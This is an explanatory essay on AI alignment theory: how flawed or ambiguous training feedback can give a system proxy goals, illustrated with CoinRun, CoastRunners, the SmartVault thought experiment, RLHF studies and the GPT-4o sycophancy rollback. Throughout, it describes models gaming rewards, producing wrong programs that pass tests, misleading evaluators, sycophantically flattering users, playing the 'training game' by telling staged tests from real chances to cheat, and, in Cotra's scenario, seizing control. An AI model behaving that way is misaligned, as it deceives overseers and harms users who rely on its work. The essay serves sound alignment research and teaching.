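# How flawed training feedback can give an AI the wrong goals, and whether outer and inner misalignment can be told apart

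## What outer and inner alignment mean

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build them intend. A system that learns from reward can fail to do this in two ways. Its designers may reward something other than what they want, which is a failure of outer alignment. Or the system may learn a goal that differs from what they rewarded, which is a failure of inner alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gave the two terms their standard definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written for governments, makes nearly the same distinction between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation".

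### How reward shapes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that takes in what the system observes and puts out an action. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. After the policy acts, a reward function assigns a number to the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely and actions followed by low reward become less likely. Training a chatbot on human ratings works the same way, with the reply as the action and the rating, or another model's prediction of it, as the reward.

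The reward is an input to the learning algorithm, which uses it to change the policy's parameters. Once training ends, the parameters determine the policy's behavior, and, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the system's actions no longer depend on the criterion that selected it. Training on a reward therefore doesn't imply that the policy contains the reward function or seeks reward.

The training distribution is the set of situations that come up in training, together with how often each comes up. A programmer can write a reward function that has a value for every conceivable situation, but the learning algorithm uses only its values for situations that occurred. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this formally. A scoring function s rates a network f_θ, with parameters θ, on training data D_train. Two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may give networks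 that both score well on D_train but behave differently on new data D_test. If their scores are equal, which network training produces depends on the training method's inductive bias (its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well) and on luck, such as the random starting values of the parameters.

Shah and colleagues describe a game agent that shows how little a reward function may influence behaviour after training. The agent moves through a 3D world, gaining points for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and losing points for visiting them in a wrong one. In training, a partner bot often demonstrated the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visits the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed that bot too, and did far worse than a random policy. It could observe its past reward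 the whole time, so in principle it had the information that something had gone wrong. The reward function was not at fault, because it never gave points for following another bot.

Continual training does not remove the problem. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger argued that each new data point is a small deployment, because the system has to act on it before any correction arrives. He worried about mistakes that leave no time for repair, since further training takes care of the others.

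### The 2019 definitions

Hubinger and colleagues wrote about a narrower case than "inner alignment" now suggests, in which the trained network itself runs a search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A learning algorithm fits this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A trained network may be like the bottle cap, following rules of thumb that training selected, or it may run its own search.

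If a trained network itself performs optimization, there are two optimizers. The learning algorithm is the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among networks is the base objective. In reinforcement learning, that is generally the expected total reward. The network is the mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above), and the criterion it uses to select among its possible outputs is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective or train a model to supply it. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion turned out to produce good scores in training, without anyone having written it.

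On the simplifying assumption that the network's policy is optimal for its mesa-objective, the two are related like this:

θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The learning algorithm picks the parameters θ whose policy π_θ scores highest, on average, under the base objective. That policy is the one that does best under the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective therefore affects selection only through behaviour, so selection favours neither of two networks that behave the same in training but have different mesa-objectives.

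The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, while the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not robustly beyond it.

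Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but rewarding the agent for reaching anything red would have produced exactly the same scores. The agent is then placed in mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. It is robustly aligned if it reliably navigates to the blue doors, and pseudo-aligned if it reliably navigates to the red objects. It might also wander and reach neither, which would be a failure of ability rather than of goal. Programmers who had only the training scores could not tell whether the agent was robustly aligned or pseudo-aligned.

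More informative training data would help in some cases but not all. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine an environment where the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, which lights it after ten seconds, and where the reward depends only on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light, not the press. But an agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight will both press as often as they can. Because training selects on behavior, it can't favor one over the other.

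All of this was theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also noted that it would be hard to check a given network for it without a precise general definition of "optimizer". Shah and colleagues dropped the requirement of an internal search. They count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, whether or not the network represents the goal. In this looser usage, a learned goal is whatever the trained system actually pursues, and a mesa-objective is a learned goal that the system pursues through an internal search.

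### The boat and the coin

The standard example of a bad reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that was meant to finish the race. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would go with racing well. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track.

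A better learner would not have stopped the CoastRunners agent from going in circles. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make a task easier to learn, and observes that this one changed the optimal policy to going in circles. Some shaping rewards cannot do that, because they subtract as much for moving away from the finish as they add for moving toward it, so the total over a closed loop is zero. The targets in CoastRunners instead gave points again on every lap.

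Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built the opposite case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and none for anything else, which was the correct reward because the researchers wanted it to get the coin. They trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent got past the obstacles as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

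This is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues define it as occurring when a model in a new setting has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behavior does not fit that goal and does fit another. The capabilities condition excludes systems that simply break. Langosco and colleagues add a statistical test that compares how probable the agent's path is if a goal produced it with how probable it is if a fixed rule from observations to actions produced it. In a small grid world, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 to paths of a policy that had become lost. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun rests on observing the agent and on further experiments.

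One of those experiments tested which wrong goal the agent had learned. Its behavior fit both "move right" and "go to the end wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The critic, the part of the system that learns to predict future reward and guides the policy's training, instead assigned the highest value to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. One training run had produced two different proxies, which is a reason to use the phrase "the learned goal" with some care.

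The agent's failure is harder to measure than retellings suggest, because a randomly placed coin is often in the agent's path, and the agent can get it without seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with the same amount of training, reports that the standard agent got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues computed their own baseline, for a policy that treats the coin as invisible, and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy would, so saying it "ignored the coin" is roughly right but slightly too strong.

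They also varied the levels without changing the reward. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it at test time, and more randomization helped further. This is good evidence that the agent learned the wrong goal because the range of levels was narrow, not because the reward was defective. Some cases need much more variation. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

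The boat and coin examples differ in how much reward the model earns. As Langosco and colleagues note, a model that exploits a misspecified reward scores high on it while behaving badly, whereas a model whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on the reward it trained on. The CoinRun experiment is now old and used a small network in an arcade game, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain goal misgeneralization. It shows that this kind of failure can happen but provides little evidence of how often to expect it. Shah and colleagues say the same of many of their own examples, which they designed to produce the failure.

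### Wrong by which standard?

CoinRun is a clear case of inner misalignment partly because its reward matched the designers' intention, so a goal that departed from one also departed from the other. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) likewise assumes a perfect reward when it frames the inner alignment problem as how to make the model pursue the intended objective instead of a correlated proxy. When the reward is flawed, it differs from the intention, so calling a goal "wrong" requires specifying which of the two it departs from.

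The 2019 definition of inner alignment judges a model's goals against the reward. Hubinger kept this standard in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), where inner alignment compares the mesa-objective with the base objective, and agreement with humans is a separate property called intent alignment. When people say an AI has the wrong goals, they usually mean goals its developers didn't intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls a model misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers intended.

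The two standards lead to different conclusions about the same system. The boat's goals in this table are assumptions, because OpenAI reported the agent's behavior but not the goal it had learned.

| Learned goal | Judged against the reward | Judged against the intention |
|---|---|---|
| Boat: hit as many targets as possible | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Boat: finish the race | Misaligned | Aligned |
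| Boat: stay in the lagoon, targets or no targets | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| CoinRun: get the coin | Aligned | Aligned |
| CoinRun: move right | Misaligned | Misaligned |

Under the 2019 definition, a boat that learns to hit targets is inner aligned, even if it rams other boats, because its goal matches its reward. The same definition makes a boat inner misaligned if it learns to finish the race, as the designers hoped, despite being rewarded for hitting targets. In the actual game, training would probably have removed that goal, because circling earned more reward. But if every training track had its targets along the racing line, racing and target-hitting would have earned about the same, and inductive bias could have led the boat to learn the goal of racing. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* allows for such a case, because under its definitions outer and inner alignment together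 imply intent alignment, but a system can be intent aligned without having both.

Whether an outer failure causes inner misalignment depends on whether inner misalignment is measured against the reward or the designers' intention. The claim seems meant for a policy that accurately learns a bad reward, but that policy has no inner misalignment when measured against the reward. It is misaligned with the intention, but the claim is then close to a truism, since the policy learned what it was rewarded for.

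One version of the claim holds whether the learned goal is compared with the reward or with the intended goal. A flawed reward might lead to a learned goal that matches neither, like that of the boat that stays in the lagoon after the targets have gone. A reward for finishing the race would hardly have taught it to stay there. But this version needs a separate argument for why flaws in a reward should push a policy toward some third goal and not just toward the flawed reward.

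### Three senses of separation

Whether outer and inner misalignment can be separated is also more than one question.

The distinction between outer and inner misalignment can be used to classify a failure that has already happened. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If training contained few harmful requests, the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback, and the model misgeneralized. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues left the case open. In *Pop quiz*, Rohin Shah has since called sorting failures this way misguided. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo instead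 redefines the categories by main cause: incorrect training rewards for outer misalignment, and inductive biases for inner misalignment.

Asking whether the two can be told apart can also mean asking whether an experiment can change one factor and hold the other fixed. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved the coin in 2% of levels and kept the reward the same. Changing the reward while keeping the training distribution fixed takes more care, because a policy trained on a different reward goes to different places and so changes its own training distribution. Even if both experiments worked, they would not settle how to classify failures, just as being able to lengthen a field without changing its width does not tell us how much of its area is due to its length.

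Finally, it can be a question about dividing the work between researchers who look for a reward that captures what people want and researchers who make sure a trained system adopts it. Hubinger and colleagues treated the two jobs as connected. They wrote that if developers could keep training from producing mesa-optimizers, the inner problem would disappear, and parts of the outer problem might too, since a system that does not optimize may never push a flawed objective to a harmful extreme. Alex Turner of the Center for Human-Compatible AI went further in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), arguing that every step of the plan to capture human wishes in a loss function and then instil them in a system adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

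## Wrong, uninformed and ambiguous feedback

In CoastRunners the reward came from a fixed rule about hitting targets. Language models often get their reward from a grader instead, which may be a person, a program such as a set of tests, or another model. Graders make mistakes and sometimes lack facts they need. Even a grader that is always right can give grades that fit more than one goal.

Suppose a company asks a coding assistant for a program that merges duplicate customer records, and a grader gives the program 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The developers want programs that do what the company needs. A flaw in the grading matters if the assistant could earn more reward by predicting what the grader will pass than by writing correct programs.

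### Four conditions

A grader who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes random errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define a grading error as random if, once you know whether the answer is correct, the error doesn't depend on the question or the answer. Say the grader passes wrong programs with probability ρ⁺ and fails correct ones with probability ρ⁻. A correct program then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the advantage of being correct is

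J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If both error rates are 10%, correct programs earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so J is 0.8. As long as J is above zero, the assistant does best by writing correct programs. Trying to predict the grader earns nothing extra, because the assistant can't tell from a program whether the grader will misclick. If J is below zero, the grader passes wrong programs more often than correct ones, and training favors bugs.

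Some models tolerate much more random error in their rewards than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic graders. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of math questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they flipped 30%.

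Now suppose none of the grader's tests uses an empty customer list. A program that works except on an empty list will pass. This error is systematic because it depends on a property of the program, and a model can learn the pattern. Learning it would not help an assistant that always writes correct programs, since those pass anyway, but an assistant that sometimes fails could use it to pass with programs that skip the difficult case.

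The grader can also err systematically in the other direction, by failing correct programs. If it fails correct programs that use a library it doesn't know, even a perfect programmer gets more reward by predicting the grader. But the programmer does this by using another library, and the programs stay correct.

Egashira and colleagues produced both effects by altering the grader used to train small language models on arithmetic. When the grader passed any output containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code that ended in an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. One model learned to answer in Chinese when the grader marked every correct answer in English as wrong, and it kept improving at arithmetic.

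Feedback is uninformed if the grader lacks relevant facts that the model has. For example, the assistant might learn while exploring the company's systems that some families share one e-mail address, yet write a program that treats a shared address as proof of a duplicate. The program will then merge different people. The grader sees the code and a clean test run but not the customer data, so the grader reasonably passes the program, and looking harder at the same evidence would not reveal the mistake. Here, a model gets a better grade by predicting what the grader will approve than by doing the task correctly. The same is true wherever a fact that only the model has would change the grade.

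Finally, feedback can be correct and still ambiguous. If the grader passed exactly the correct programs on every training task, the goals "write correct programs" and "write programs this grader will pass" would earn identical rewards. CoinRun's training levels likewise did not distinguish between getting the coin and moving right.

A single set of grades can fit more than one of these descriptions. Passing the program that merges families is both an uninformed error and a systematic one, since the error depends on what the program does. The separate name for uninformed errors is useful because the grader needs access to the customer data, rather than the extra care that would help a careless grader. An uninformed grader may also get every training grade right if the missing facts never matter in training, and then the feedback is only ambiguous.

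### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to study uninformed feedback. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many sequences for one whose predicted video people would rate highly. People can't follow most of the sequences, so they judge the video. A sequence that stops a thief and a sequence that ends with a convincing fake in the diamond's place may produce the same video.

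More cameras would help up to a point, but a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool those too. Christiano and colleagues instead want to use information that the predictor already has. To predict correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though its output is only a video.

They propose adding a second output, called the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for them to be confident of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in scenarios they don't understand.

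This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, the direct translator finds the position that contains the diamond and answers accordingly. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

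The table shows what each would answer when asked whether the diamond is still there, assuming that the predictor has the facts right.

| Training scenario | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly carries it off | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that fools the person labeling | Yes | No, marked wrong | Yes |
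| A thief leaves a fake, but the person labeling knows about it | No | No | Yes, marked wrong |

The first two scenarios can't distinguish the reporters, and people would use scenarios like these if they kept to cases they understood. The third favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the labeler's mistake. If people confidently mislabel k training examples and the predictor has the facts right each time, the direct translator is marked wrong on all k and the human simulator on none. The fourth favors the direct translator, but it requires someone who knows more than the video shows.

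If people make no mistakes and have no extra information, both reporters get a perfect score. They would differ only later, when the SmartVault found a theft that nobody could detect from the video. The direct translator would report the theft, while the human simulator would report that the diamond was safe. A human simulator for the coding assistant would likewise report that the merging program works, because the grader would conclude that it does.

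Christiano and colleagues don't estimate how likely training is to produce a human simulator. They reject any training strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure, and they assume for simplicity that the predictor makes its predictions using a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They also find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn direct translation, since the predictor has already modelled the situation.

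Some evidence suggests that current language models have the required kind of knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover information about truth from a model's internal activity without labeled examples. Neither finding shows which reporter would result from training.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes the same problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on human ratings. It models raters who see only part of what an AI did. In this setting, RLHF favors the policy that looks best to the rater, which may not be the one that performs best. The paper proves that policies that look best to the rater show at least one of two failures: "deceptive inflation", where the policy makes its performance look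 better than it is, and "overjustification", where it spends effort on making a good impression.

### How real graders go wrong

Automatic graders that compare a model's answer with a reference answer mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. The graders had usually rejected these because they differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation.

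Software tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect. The attacker was looking for failures, so this isn't the rate at which ordinary bugs get through. But an assistant able to predict those tests could have earned reward for incorrect work.

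Language models that act as judges can be even easier to predict. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B approved a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer 80.6% of the time on average, while OpenAI's o1 did so 6.0% of the time. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they make the same mistakes. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. Nearly all these figures come from fixed sets of answers, though, whereas a model in training changes its answers as it learns.

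In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small study of people who evaluated language models' answers, evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and missed errors as a result. Checking whether raters agree with each other is a common safeguard, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that it may fail when raters work under the same conditions, because those conditions can push all of them toward the same mistake.

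### Human evaluators after training on human feedback

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks whose answers they could check independently. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

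For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models (models trained to predict human judgments). One had learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in this same task, and the other from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. These rewards correlated with human judgments at 0.59, nearly as well as two humans' judgments did with each other (0.63).

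They then recruited 35 experienced English readers and 10 students with Python experience. Each task had 250 questions, and readers had three minutes per question while programmers had ten. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong answers approved, before → after |
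|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved more answers in all three cases, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. In the reading task, the trained models were better at inventing evidence and keeping their arguments consistent. In the programming task, wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had no access to those tests. One passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

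The experiment is good evidence that models can learn patterns in human error from a reward that only approximates human judgment. It is weaker evidence about uninformed feedback, because the evaluators had the passage or the code and mainly lacked time, and because the study doesn't establish that the models had information showing that their answers were wrong. The models had 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact percentages.

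*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a similar bias gets from raters into a model. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. To a first approximation, the paper shows, RLHF makes a model more sycophantic if, among the answers the model would give before RLHF, those that endorse the user's belief get a higher average reward than those that don't. Biased raters can create such a gap when a reward model learns from their choices between pairs of answers. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that these gaps were common and shifted the model's behavior in every configuration they considered.

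### User ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and then withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

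OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI wrote that they had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

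It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI described its assessment as early and reported no experiment that removed only the ratings. But the case fits the description of a systematic error, since the ratings depended on how agreeable an answer was. Some of the feedback was probably uninformed as well. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can rate the warmth of the answer immediately, but they won't know for months whether it was good advice.

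The tests before release had a similar weakness, because they relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If such ratings reward agreeableness in training, they are unlikely to expose it in testing. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, and the results, including the ratings, were favorable. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

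Another company's product shows signs of this pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify conversations on Claude.ai by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. When the risk was to beliefs, it most often came from sycophantically validating what the user already thought. This is a correlation and doesn't show that anyone trained a model on those ratings, but it suggests that such training would favor responses that risk such distortion.

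### What better labels leave open

More accurate grades help. When Wen and colleagues retrained their models with a reward for actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. Evaluators also became better calibrated on programming.

Yet correcting the grades doesn't remove every goal that involves the grader. Suppose the coding assistant's developers add a test for empty lists. An assistant that aims to pass the old tests now loses reward, but one that aims to pass the updated tests doesn't. Once the grader is right about every training task, the feedback is no longer wrong, but it is ambiguous, because aiming to pass and aiming to be correct earn the same reward.

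Christiano and colleagues repeatedly ran into this problem when looking for data that would distinguish their two reporters. One idea was to let a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software vulnerabilities, an observer may not think to check for it, so a reporter that simulates the observer will give wrong answers. But a reporter could instead simulate an observer who checks for all one hundred, which would match the operator's labels and still miss a theft that relied on physics no human understood.

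Christiano and colleagues next imagined AI assistants that teach people more about the world, so that people could label harder cases. The reporter could then simulate these better-informed people. Its answers would still be wrong about anything the predictor had learned and people had not. They think it plausible that training a predictor is sometimes a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than explaining the same facts to people. A third idea was for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, that model might not contain anything recognizable as a diamond, so people could no longer use it to answer the question.

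*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* uses evaluators of varying quality to train a language model and tells the model which kind it faces, so that developers can ask the deployed model for answers fit for an ideal evaluator. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator. The model might extrapolate to true answers or to answers a very careful human would approve, and the labels alone can't determine which.

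The training method's inductive bias then determines the choice, and Christiano and colleagues regard correcting that bias as a more fundamental obstacle than errors in the data. They see several promising ways to handle errors, such as penalizing an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, or training another model to point out what the labeler may have missed. They also note that a training method biased toward the direct translator would still produce it despite a small number of wrong labels.

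## Why systematic errors favour a proxy goal

Correct grades leave the goal of doing the task and the goal of satisfying the grader tied. Systematic errors break the tie, because a model that satisfies the grader can then earn more than a model that does the task. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that this would push advanced models toward goals that nobody intended. In steps, the argument is:

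1. Graders make systematic errors.
2. A capable model can predict many of those errors.
3. A model that acts on its predictions earns more reward than one that pursues the intended goal.
4. Training strengthens whatever in the model produced the reward.
5. What training strengthened goes on guiding the model in situations that never came up in training.

If all five premises are true, the model ends up with a proxy goal such as "do whatever the grader will approve", and it keeps pursuing that goal when the grader is mistaken or absent.

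Cotra presents the argument through a fictional company, Magma, which trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Magma uses reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance, across many kinds of task, and takes only obvious safety measures. Alex adopts a strategy she calls "playing the training game", which means behaving well to the extent that its graders can tell the difference, and knowingly going against their intent when that earns more reward. She also argues that Alex would eventually seize control from humans, but that conclusion needs further premises, which someone could reject while still accepting that training would give Alex a proxy goal.

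Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb is that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. If supervisors regularly reward answers because of their own false beliefs, being convincing correlates with reward more consistently than being truthful does.

### Errors that a model can predict

We already have good evidence that graders err systematically. Cotra adds that some errors are so widely shared that hiring more careful graders might not remove them. People tend to underrate rare disasters, harms spread thinly over many victims, and the long-term drawbacks of quick fixes. Cotra also imagines the Catholic Church training Alex, her hypothetical AI, in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for hiding or softening this than for saying so, and even the best scholars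 of the age would have graded it no more accurately.

Using many graders with different biases could cancel out their errors, but only if the model can't tell which grader it has. Suppose one grader adds 0.1 to the reward for a politically slanted answer and another subtracts 0.1. A model that can't tell them apart gains nothing on average from slanting its answers. But if it guesses the grader correctly 75% of the time and slants accordingly, it gains 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05 per slanted answer. Cotra expects a capable model to pick up cues about which grader it has. She also points out that some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone, so no mixture of graders would cancel the reward for them.

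Cotra thinks better-informed graders would prevent some deception, but the model could always behave as if the best-informed graders available were judging it, and exploit whatever those graders get wrong. Better-informed graders have the same limit in the SmartVault.

Predicting errors may require what both works call situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades. In a test by Ngo and colleagues, an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions on topics such as how models like it are built and trained. But answering such questions doesn't show that a model can predict that a particular grader will miss a particular bug.

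A model can also adapt to a grader's errors without knowing anything about the grader. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the model learned to write programs that passed tests it had never seen, and nothing in the study required it to reason about the people who wrote the tests. So the premise that models can predict errors can be read weakly, to mean that their behavior comes to fit a pattern in the errors, or strongly, to mean that they work out what the grader will approve. The weak reading is easier to establish, but fitting a pattern may give a model only a collection of habits. A general goal of satisfying the grader seems to require that the model work out what the grader will approve.

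### What honesty costs

Suppose the coding assistant writes a correct program for each of 100 tasks, and the grader wrongly fails two of them in a way the assistant could have predicted. The assistant earns 98 points. An assistant that writes correct programs for the other 98 tasks, but submits what the grader will pass on these two, earns 100.

Cotra argues that honesty can at best earn as much reward as playing the training game. Even that would require developers to remove every training situation in which the model could see that dishonesty would earn more, which she expects to be very hard once the model knows important things that people don't. If they succeeded, she thinks the model would still be more likely to play the training game than to be honest, but she doesn't argue for this.

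Her comparison assumes that the model is good at predicting the grader's errors. If the model gains one point when it correctly predicts an error and loses one when the grader is right, departing from the task raises its expected score only if its predictions are right more than half the time. Developers can raise that threshold with larger penalties. If the model loses nine points when it is caught, it has to be right more than 90% of the time. Developers can also stage opportunities to cheat and penalize a model that takes them, which makes every real opportunity look riskier.

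These measures should reduce cheating, but Ngo and colleagues warn that a model penalized for the misbehavior supervisors catch also learns which misbehavior they miss. Supervisors may then find it hard to tell a model that behaves better from one that misbehaves in ways they don't notice. A model may also be able to tell when an opportunity to cheat isn't staged. Cotra imagines that Alex finds a software flaw that it can recognize only because it has learned something about computer hardware that no engineer knows. Alex could be fairly sure that the opportunity wasn't a test, because nobody could have set it up.

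### Five errors against twenty bits

An honest model might be simpler than a dishonest one, which has to keep track of both what is true and what to say, so gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters) might find it more easily. Cotra allows that this could matter if honesty and dishonesty earned nearly equal rewards, but doubts that it would outweigh a substantially higher reward for dishonesty.

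An example with invented numbers shows how simplicity and errors trade off. Suppose training chooses between two goals according to how simple they are and how well they predict the grades. A simpler goal has a shorter description, measured in bits, and each extra bit halves a goal's initial odds. The goal of predicting the grader takes 20 more bits than the intended goal, because its description must cover the grader as well as the task. Its initial odds against the intended goal are therefore 1 to 2²⁰, or about one to a million.

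Suppose the grade each goal predicts has a 95% probability under that goal. When the grade is correct, both goals predict it, so the odds between them don't change. When the grader makes a predictable error, the resulting grade has a 95% probability under the grader-predicting goal and a 5% probability under the intended goal. Each such error multiplies the odds in favour of the grader-predicting goal by 19, which is log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 bits of evidence.

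Four systematic errors favor the grader-predicting goal by 17.0 bits, less than the 20 required, so the intended goal stays ahead. Five favor it by 21.2 bits, which puts it ahead. The result is the same with a hundred correct labels or a billion, because correct labels favor neither goal. Random errors don't change the result either, since neither goal predicts them.

The intended goal could do better if the model memorized the errors as exceptions. If each exception takes 2 bits, five take only 10, and the intended goal stays ahead. The two goals now tie at ten errors, and the grader-predicting goal comes out ahead only above that number.

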